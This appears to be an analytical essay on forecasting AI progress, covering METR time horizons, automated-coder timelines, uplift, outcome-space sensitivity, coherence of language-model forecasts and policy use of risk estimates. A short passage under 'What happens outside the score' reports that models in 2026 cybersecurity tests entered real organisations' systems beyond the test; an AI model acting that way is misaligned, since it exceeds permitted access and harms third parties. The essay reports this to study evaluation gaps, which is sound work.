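| 50% time horizon, Cotra | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February 2026 |

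Forecasters made these errors even though they knew the possible scores in advance. Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025, a year before he expected them to reach 32%. He expected them to reach 97% in 2030.

Todd blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The LEAP forecast seems to lean even further toward the older trend. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours on April 20, as the older trend predicts, gives 3.4 hours by the end of the year. This matches the experts' median, though perhaps few panelists did the calculation. METR's estimate of the trend since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, gives about 11 hours.

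Todd's other mistake was not fully appreciating that, with steady progress on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who saw 2% become 4% and added another 2 points would predict 6%, when another doubling would give 8%. Scores above 50% can't double, so a common alternative is log-odds, the logarithm of passes divided by failures. On that scale, the rise from 40% to 94% on FrontierMath is about as large as a rise from 2% to 32%.

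Test suites can also run out of difficult tasks, as Cotra's forecast shows. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that the 50% horizon would exceed roughly 15 hours. METR has warned since May that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so most of the forecast's probability was on values that the suite could barely measure. Even the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

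Later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours and doubted that METR could build enough tasks to check it. METR has since added longer tasks. But a forecaster who writes a question about a suite should say what happens if the suite can no longer distinguish between the best models. Otherwise, the organisers may have to either resolve the question with an unreliable number or cancel it.

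Scoring many forecasts together again raises the problem of how to weight them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with the predictions in *AI 2027*. Averaging by category put progress at 58–66% of the predicted speed, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower range. By July, new data had raised their preliminary figure to about 75%.

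### From a time horizon to automated coding

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) used METR's suite to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all of an AI company's human programmers. It extended the trend in time horizons and relied on a guess about how long a horizon the Automated Coder would need. It also adjusted for slower growth in compute and other inputs, and for AI speeding up its own development.

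The suite doesn't define which horizon is long enough. The shape of the trend is also disputed. The project argued that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. An ordinary exponential trend never becomes infinite, but a trend can if each doubling takes less time than the last. The table compares the two kinds of trend for invented horizon requirements, starting from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026.

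| Horizon required for the Automated Coder | Wait if every doubling takes 4 months | Wait if the first takes 4 months and each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 15 months | 13 months |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 30 months | 22 months |
| 10 working years | 43 months | 27 months |
| 100 working years | 56 months | 31 months |

Requiring a horizon of a hundred years instead of one delays the forecast date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant. If doubling times shrink, the delay is only nine months, because the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whatever the requirement. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which horizon is required and whether doubling times shrink, and no score can settle either judgment. Eli Lifland made a third judgment when he moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the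 model might have unknown flaws and AI might run short of training data.

By August 2026 the project regarded these as "huge weaknesses" and doubted that any finite horizon corresponded to the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to place the milestone, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. Its authors prefer the uplift method. In the simple version of that method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

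Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in about May 2028. If the milestone requires an uplift of 32 instead, it arrives only three or four months later. Uplift is appealing as a measure because a wrong guess about the end point changes the forecast much less than it does with time horizons.

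The drawback is that nobody knows the starting point. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other figures, the wait is 33 months if the starting uplift is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4. The project has replaced a well-measured quantity whose target was unclear with one that has a clearer target but is poorly measured. The change may be worthwhile, but it moves the forecast away from the fixed suite that made the original method attractive.

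Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is limited evidence because the same person guessed the inputs for each method, and the post acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

A fixed task can help measure uplift. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8. This compares two models on one task. To estimate the uplift over working without AI, someone would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 helps and whether other research tasks show similar speed-ups.

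For the project's November update, Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. Those runs gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. So even with much of the same new evidence, the choice of which quantity to extrapolate moved the date by more than a year.

### From the suite to the workplace

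METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work. METR bases its task times on skilled people who were new to the task, like freelancers, and an employee who already knows the project would be faster. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs.

Data from AI companies suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured its coding agents' performance on internal work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. It also reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The 46% figure would change a great deal if OpenAI gave the agents more of one kind of work and less of the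 other.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with horizons estimated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's reconstruction gives 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do.

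The size of the 33-fold gap is uncertain. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from another index and is far above the 3.1 hours that METR measured in May, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Naam also responds to critics who suggest that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. If 15% were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, this alone would make the 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap, but it would take an unusually large number of them to explain most of it.

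Other evidence agrees with Naam's. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

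A strict pass mark can hide progress in the workplace too. According to Newsroom America, METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. A chart of how many designs METR's staff found useful would have stayed at zero.

In mathematics, test results did carry over to real work, and sooner than forecasters expected. Todd had assumed a wide gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027. A survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054. OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, the same month that Todd records a score of 94% on FrontierMath. Proofs can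 be checked much as test answers can, which may be why the skill transferred. If so, test scores should predict real work best where that work is also easy to check.

The Remote Labor Index falls between a test suite and outcomes with no fixed list of tasks. It gives AI agents a fixed set of real freelance projects that clients paid for, but people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's, and they may disagree. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

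The rise is harder to dismiss than a gain on a suite of clean tasks, because the projects include the flaws and vagueness of real requests. But it doesn't mean AI could take over 41.3% of freelance work, because the projects come with a written brief and a person's finished work for comparison, while a freelancer also has to find clients, agree on what they want and deal with changes. A forecaster could reasonably use the index to predict which kinds of project clients will give to AI first, but would need other evidence to predict how many freelancers will lose work.

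### What happens outside the score

A test suite has a finite list of scores, but running it can have consequences that aren't on the list. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations outside the test. The scores for such tests record only whether the model reached its target, so a forecaster could have predicted every score correctly without warning of these break-ins.

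Testers can add an entry for such behaviour once they have thought of it, but if it is rare, they may run thousands of tests without seeing it. If it never occurs in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its probability is roughly 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 runs. At that probability, it would occur about 30,000 times if people used the model 100 million times in the same way.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour in response to each prompt, even if it doesn't do so when tested. This gives them more information from the same number of tests. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows, and extend that trend to the number of prompts expected in use.

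Suppose the highest probability of failure is 1 in 100,000 among 100 prompts, 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts and 1 in 1,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, a million prompts will include one with a probability of about 1 in 10. A tester who only counted failures would probably have seen none and concluded that the model was safe. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, such forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as were in the test set.

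The method assumes that people will use the model in much the same way as the testers did. Attackers won't, because they search for prompts that work, and an agent with internet access may meet situations that no test prompt resembles. The method also needs a description of the behaviour precise enough to estimate its probability. Testers can use Good–Turing estimates to gauge how often new kinds of behaviour will appear in similar tests, but not to work out what those behaviours will be.

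## Testing and reporting how far a forecast depends on its outcome space

A forecaster can measure how much a forecast depends on the list of outcomes, the wording or the scale by asking about the same event in more than one way. This check doesn't require waiting for the outcome, so it works as well for a catastrophe by 2100 as for next month's test score.

### How to run the test

The organisers first write two or three outcome spaces that informed people would accept, and one definition of the event that applies to all of them. They should do this before anyone forecasts, so that they can't pick the list that produces the figure they want. To forecast whether AI progress will accelerate by 2030, they might use a yes-or-no question, the five-option list built from the OECD's scenarios, and a question about the probability of acceleration by each of several years.

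They then randomly assign people to the versions. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 80 people per group are usually enough to detect a gap of 9 points, but detecting a gap of 3 points requires about 700 per group. A lone forecaster can answer the versions on separate days, without looking up the earlier answers. This comparison works best over many questions, because a person's answer to the same question also varies from day to day. Having some participants answer the same version twice measures that variation.

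The next step is to check that the probabilities on each list add up to 100%, that the event gets the same probability on every list, and that no event is given a higher probability than another that it entails. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure all failures of these checks on one scale. They treat each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee per dollar of bets. If a forecaster gives an event 22% on one list and 13% on another, the trader buys at 13 cents, sells at 22 cents and makes 9 cents on two $1 bets, or 4.5 cents per dollar. This figure also measures how far the answers are from agreement, since both would have to move by 4.5 points to meet at 17.5%.

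A forecaster can pass these checks without knowing anything about the questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that answering 50% to every yes-or-no question satisfies several of the checks.

If a check fails, the organisers should show people both of their answers and ask them to explain the difference. If someone understood the event differently on the two lists, they can keep both answers, and the organisers should publish both definitions. If someone had overlooked a real possibility until they saw it on the longer list, they should revise their answer to the shorter one. If neither explanation applies, the organisers can correct the answers or report the gap.

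### Correcting for the pull towards an even split

Suppose the averages are 22% on a two-option list and 13% on a five-option one. The weighted-average model, in which people mix their belief with an even split, gives two equations:

0.22 = (1 − w) × belief + w/2

0.13 = (1 − w) × belief + w/5

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.09 = 0.3w, so w is 0.3. The belief is then (0.22 − 0.15) / 0.7, or 10%.

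The corrected figure is lower than both answers because both lists biased the answer upwards. Averaging the two answers would have given 17.5%, which is coherent but further from the belief than the 13% was, so removing an inconsistency does not necessarily remove a bias.

The correction depends heavily on which model is used. The entropy model, which raises each belief to a power and rescales the results, can fit the same two answers with quite different beliefs.

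| Assumption | Belief behind answers of 22% and 13% |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | 10% |
| Entropy model, if people's other four answers on the longer list are equal | 9% |
| Entropy model, if those four answers are roughly 46%, 14%, 14% and 14% | 0.8% |
| No pull: the longer list reminded people of real alternatives | About 13% |

The weighted average gives 10% whatever the other four answers are, so this data can't be used to choose between 10% and 0.8%. A ten-option list would barely help, because the weighted average predicts an answer of 10% on it and the entropy model in the third row predicts about 8%. Distinguishing between those two predictions would take more than 1,000 people per group.

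Even if the weighted average is the right model, sampling error also makes the corrected belief uncertain. With 150 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, its 95% range is about 4% to 16%. People may also differ in how strongly the list affects them (w). If half of them believe 2% and have a w of 0.6, and the other half believe 18% and have a w of 0, the correction gives 13%, although the average belief is 10%.

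The model fails if the gap between these two lists is more than 30 points, which would imply a w above 1, or is in the wrong direction, which would imply a negative w. A very low answer also limits how much correction is possible, because under the model no answer can be below w/n. A person who gives 0.4% on a yes-or-no question therefore has a w of at most 0.008. Superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was about that low, so the pull towards one half can have raised it only slightly, though other effects of the format may have raised it more.

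The correction is good enough to show how large the problem might be. It shouldn't replace the original answers in a published forecast.

### Scores depend on the length of the list

Forecasts made on different lists are also hard for an organiser to compare, because longer lists lead to worse scores. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, someone who gives each of n options a probability of 1/n always scores −log n, which gets worse as n grows. The squared-error score over all the options, where lower is better, behaves similarly.

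| Options, all equally likely | Log score (natural logarithm) | Squared-error score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −1.61 | 0.80 |
| 10 | −2.30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | −4.61 | 0.99 |

The forecaster with 100 options isn't any more ignorant than the one with two. They have answered a harder question.

Scoring everyone relative to an even split, by adding log n for a list of n options, makes the score depend on the length of the list. Suppose a forecaster gives "accelerates" a 50% probability, and it happens. The adjusted score is 0 on a two-option list and 0.92 on a five-option list, although the belief and the event are the same. It is safer to compare forecasters only when they have used the same list, because the baseline then cancels out.

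Even then, the choice of the list of outcomes can determine which forecaster scores better. In this invented example, two forecasters give probabilities for AI progress, and progress continues at its previous pace.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | 40% | 20% |
| Continues | 50% | 20% |
| Slows | 10% | 60% |
| Log score on all three options | −0.69 | −1.61 |
| Log score if "continues" and "slows" become "does not accelerate" | −0.51 | −0.22 |

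Ana scores better than Ben on the full list but worse on the merged one. The same reversal can occur in average scores over many questions. If 10% of such questions ended in acceleration, 80% in continuation and 10% in a slowdown, Ana would average −0.88 and Ben −1.50 on the full list, but Ana would average −0.55 and Ben −0.36 on the merged one.

Splitting the log score into two parts shows why. The score on the full list equals the score on the merged list plus the logarithm of the true outcome's share of the probability the forecaster gave its group. The two parts are −0.51 and −0.18 for Ana, and −0.22 and −1.39 for Ben. Ben was better at judging whether progress would accelerate, and Ana was much better at judging what would happen if it didn't. An organiser who publishes both parts lets readers use whichever matters to their decision.

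### Whether language models give coherent forecasts

Running the test on people is slow and expensive, but AI forecasters can do it cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast that took an AI system five minutes and cost $8. At that price, ten runs on each of three lists would cost $240. Each run needs its own conversation, because language models are far more consistent within one conversation than across several.

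In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about political and economic events to test whether their forecasts followed the rules of probability. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 50% to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55% to someone who isn't a Democrat winning. It also gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date and 80% to Russia controlling at least 75% of it, although the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. For almost every combination of model and rule, the forecasts broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the related questions came in one chat, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and another model, Gemma 4, failed only one scenario in 30. The study used only ten scenarios per rule. It also counted any deviation, however small, so its failure rates don't show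 how serious the failures were.

Andrews and Sarkar measured the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting a model's incoherent probabilities. They asked 15 models for the probability that a share's return the next day would fall into one of four ranges, or into any combination of two or three of them, which makes 14 events. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, but more coherent models tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence nearly disappeared when the prompt listed all 14 events at once, and rose sharply when the prompt said that the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%". Averaging several runs helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical in every run.

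These results concern short-term share prices, but the method also works for distant events. Andrews and Sarkar asked about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar without waiting for any of the outcomes. Someone could apply the same test now to a partition of AI outcomes for 2040.

Evidence suggests that when models are asked separately about each option in a partition, their probabilities often don't add up to 100%. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave models short texts and three labels, exactly one of which applied. Jev, a model built to return probabilities, gave the three labels a total of 114% when asked about each separately. Qwen3.8-27B's total was 71%, based on the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word. The task was classification, but forecast probabilities must also total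 100% when exactly one of the listed outcomes will occur.

Jev's excess looks a little like people's tendency to shift their probabilities towards an even split. For a yes-or-no question, an even split is 50%, while the probabilities of the three labels should average 33%. A w of 0.28 would raise that average to 38%, which matches Jev's. It would also lower the average answer to "is it one of the other two labels?" by 4.7 points, close to the actual shortfall of 4.3. But it should have lowered the answers to "is it not this label?" by the same amount, and those were slightly too high. A pull towards 50% therefore explains only some of Jev's errors, and it can't explain Qwen's total of 71%.

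The problem can be worse when several AI agents share the work. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four agents that each estimated the chance that the largest stock-market debut of a US AI start-up in 2026 would come from a different sector. Together the sectors covered every possibility, but no agent knew about the others, and their probabilities added up to 250%. Four answers of 50% would have added up to only 200%, so a pull towards one half isn't enough to explain the total. Across 1,876 sets of linked questions, partitions were the hardest relation to satisfy, and telling models about the partition in the prompt didn't solve the problem.

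Software can correct such totals afterwards in more than one way. Suppose the four answers had been 90%, 60%, 50% and 50%. Dividing each by 2.5 gives 36%, 24%, 20% and 20%. Subtracting 37.5 points from each gives 52.5%, 22.5%, 12.5% and 12.5%, which is the nearest coherent forecast by squared distance. The subtraction lowers the total squared error by 0.56 whichever sector wins, but 52.5% may still be a poor forecast. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent under some rules, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

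### What yes-or-no benchmarks miss

Paleka and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions, as did the Forecasting Research Institute in ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that most of Good Judgment's clients need probabilities for several options or for a quantity. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in criticizing tests on which AI does well, but it is right that ForecastBench doesn't test these kinds of forecasts.

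Scoring forecasts on separate yes-or-no questions barely penalizes a model whose probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes don't add up to 100% when they should. Suppose exactly one of ten companies will have the top-ranked model next June, and a forecaster who can't tell them apart gives each 10%. The average squared error is 0.09. A model that gives each company 20%, for an impossible total of 200%, has an average squared error of 0.10. On a benchmark with hundreds of unrelated questions, this difference would be easy to miss. A better benchmark would ask about all ten companies together, ask about each separately, and report the gap between the two sets of answers. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) takes a step in this direction by checking whether a model's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%.

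How large the gap between two forecasters looks also depends on the scale of the score. In April 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3 and the best AI scored 75.8 on ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets, on an index where 100 is perfect. Good Judgment also reports the squared errors, 0.039 and 0.059, and calls the AI's error about 50% larger. The index apparently uses the square roots of these errors, and on that scale the AI's error is 23% larger.

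That lead is also weak evidence of how people and machines compare now, because the superforecasters had answered different questions in 2024. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where both answered the same questions, people took the top two places and an AI system came third. Astral Codex Ten describes the two sides as statistically tied, but reports much less evidence about AI forecasts of long-term and strange events, where the choice of outcome space matters most.

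### One number, two numbers or a range

Organisers who know that a forecast depends on its outcome space have to decide what to publish. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, argues for combining the versions. His reanalysis of the 2023 AI Impacts survey pools the answers about automating all tasks and automating all occupations with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends publishing those two dates instead of a median.

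His main argument is that readers will remember one result, and if the survey offers two, they can choose the one they like. Of seven academic articles he found that cited either result, six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations. He also points out that anyone who refuses to pool the two wordings should, to be consistent, refuse to pool the two answer formats, which the survey's analysis had always combined.

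The pooled range of 2048 to 2103 describes uncertainty after the wordings have been mixed, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how much the wording matters. The range also depends on Adamczewski's use of the median forecaster's probability in each year, where the original analysis used the mean. With the mean, the 80% date was 2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations, both later than the pooled date of 2103. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

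The median can also hide a split among respondents. For 2080 and 2100, many gave a probability close to 0% that all occupations would be automated and many others gave one close to 100%, so a median in between describes few of them. Adamczewski therefore shows the spread, with the middle half of respondents giving between 1% and 60% for 2048. He also concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", because so much of the spread comes from how the survey asked its questions.

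Giving the two wordings equal weight is also a choice, as equal weighting was when Davidson averaged across units. Adding a third wording, such as "AI can do any remote job", would have changed the pooled dates even if nobody had changed their view of tasks or occupations.

A forecaster who doesn't want to pool can keep one outcome space and give a reason for choosing it, such as the decision the forecast will inform. Alternatively, they can report imprecise probabilities, giving a lower and an upper figure and making no claim about the values between them. In the example with answers of 22% and 13%, the forecaster could report either figure alone or a range from 13% to 22%.

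| What the forecaster publishes | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The answer on one chosen list | 22% or 13% | Hides the gap |
| The average of the two | 17.5% | Keeps any bias that both lists share |
| The corrected belief | 10% | Depends on an untested model |
| The range of answers | 13–22% | Excludes the corrected belief |
| The range including the correction | 10–22% | May still be too narrow |

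The fourth row shows why a range across lists isn't a confidence interval. The range reflects only the lists somebody tried, and the truth may lie outside it. The most useful report probably gives both original answers with their exact questions, followed by a range for readers who need one. A pooled figure can go in the headline if the separate figures appear next to it.

### Whether such numbers belong in policy

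The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Much of the evidence on outcome spaces supports them. Changing the answer format and adding some examples moved the public's median for extinction caused by AI from 2% to 1 in 30 million, and no AI policy could be right at both figures. Experts' estimates may vary less with the question's format, but nobody has shown how much less for this question, and there are no past extinctions against which to correct them. If a government used such a number, people might also treat it as a measurement.

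Better forecasters may not solve this. Astral Codex Ten quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits what anyone can know and people are already near that limit. AI has recently done about as well as the best people, which doesn't yet refute the prediction.

Governments can prepare for dangers without agreeing on their probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they consider it unlikely. AI planners could similarly decide in advance to reassess when, for example, AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.

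Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute would reply that this still requires forecasts, because a planner can't prepare for everything and has to judge which dangers are likely when deciding where to spend money. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger argues that policy debates already assume the risks are large enough to matter, but that people rarely state their starting probabilities. Publishing the probabilities lets critics identify the ones they reject. Karger admits that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and says the numbers may be too high or too low.

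The best evidence for this view comes from a disagreement that numerical forecasts helped to clarify. The institute brought together people worried about AI, who on average gave a 25% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics, who gave 0.1%. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of bad outcomes from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about timing, which would have been hard to discover from essays alone. But the 1,000-year question also covered more outcomes, including a halving of the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, so the broader definition may explain some of the convergence.

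A bias that affects both groups equally would leave their order unchanged. If each had a w of 0.3 on a yes-or-no question, beliefs of 25% and 0.1% would become answers of 32.5% and 15.1%. The more worried group would still give the higher answer, but the ratio between the two would fall from 250 to about 2. Noisy numbers are therefore better for seeing who is more worried, or whether a group's worry is growing, than for calculating expected losses. Karger compares the project with surveys that have tracked economists' inflation forecasts since the 1960s. The comparison supports asking the same question every year, but inflation forecasters, unlike these groups, soon learn how wrong they were.

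Others would say that only the range across defensible outcome spaces is meaningful. Reporting just the range avoids false precision, and it can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose three outcome spaces give a 0.4%, 2% and 6% chance of an AI catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. If the precaution costs $1 billion, it is worth buying at any probability above 0.1%, so the choice of outcome space doesn't matter. If it costs $30 billion, the threshold is 3%, which falls inside the range, so the range doesn't settle whether to buy it. With only the 2% figure, the precaution would have seemed not worth buying.

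This gives the best account of when sensitivity matters, because it compares the spread of the forecasts with the threshold for acting. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is decisive for the $30 billion precaution but makes no difference to the $1 billion one. However, somebody has to decide which outcome spaces are defensible. If the outcome space behind the public's 1 in 30 million is included, even the $1 billion precaution fails at the bottom of the range. If organisers choose the outcome spaces before they see the forecasts, and publish their reasons, it is at least harder to widen or narrow the range to suit a policy.
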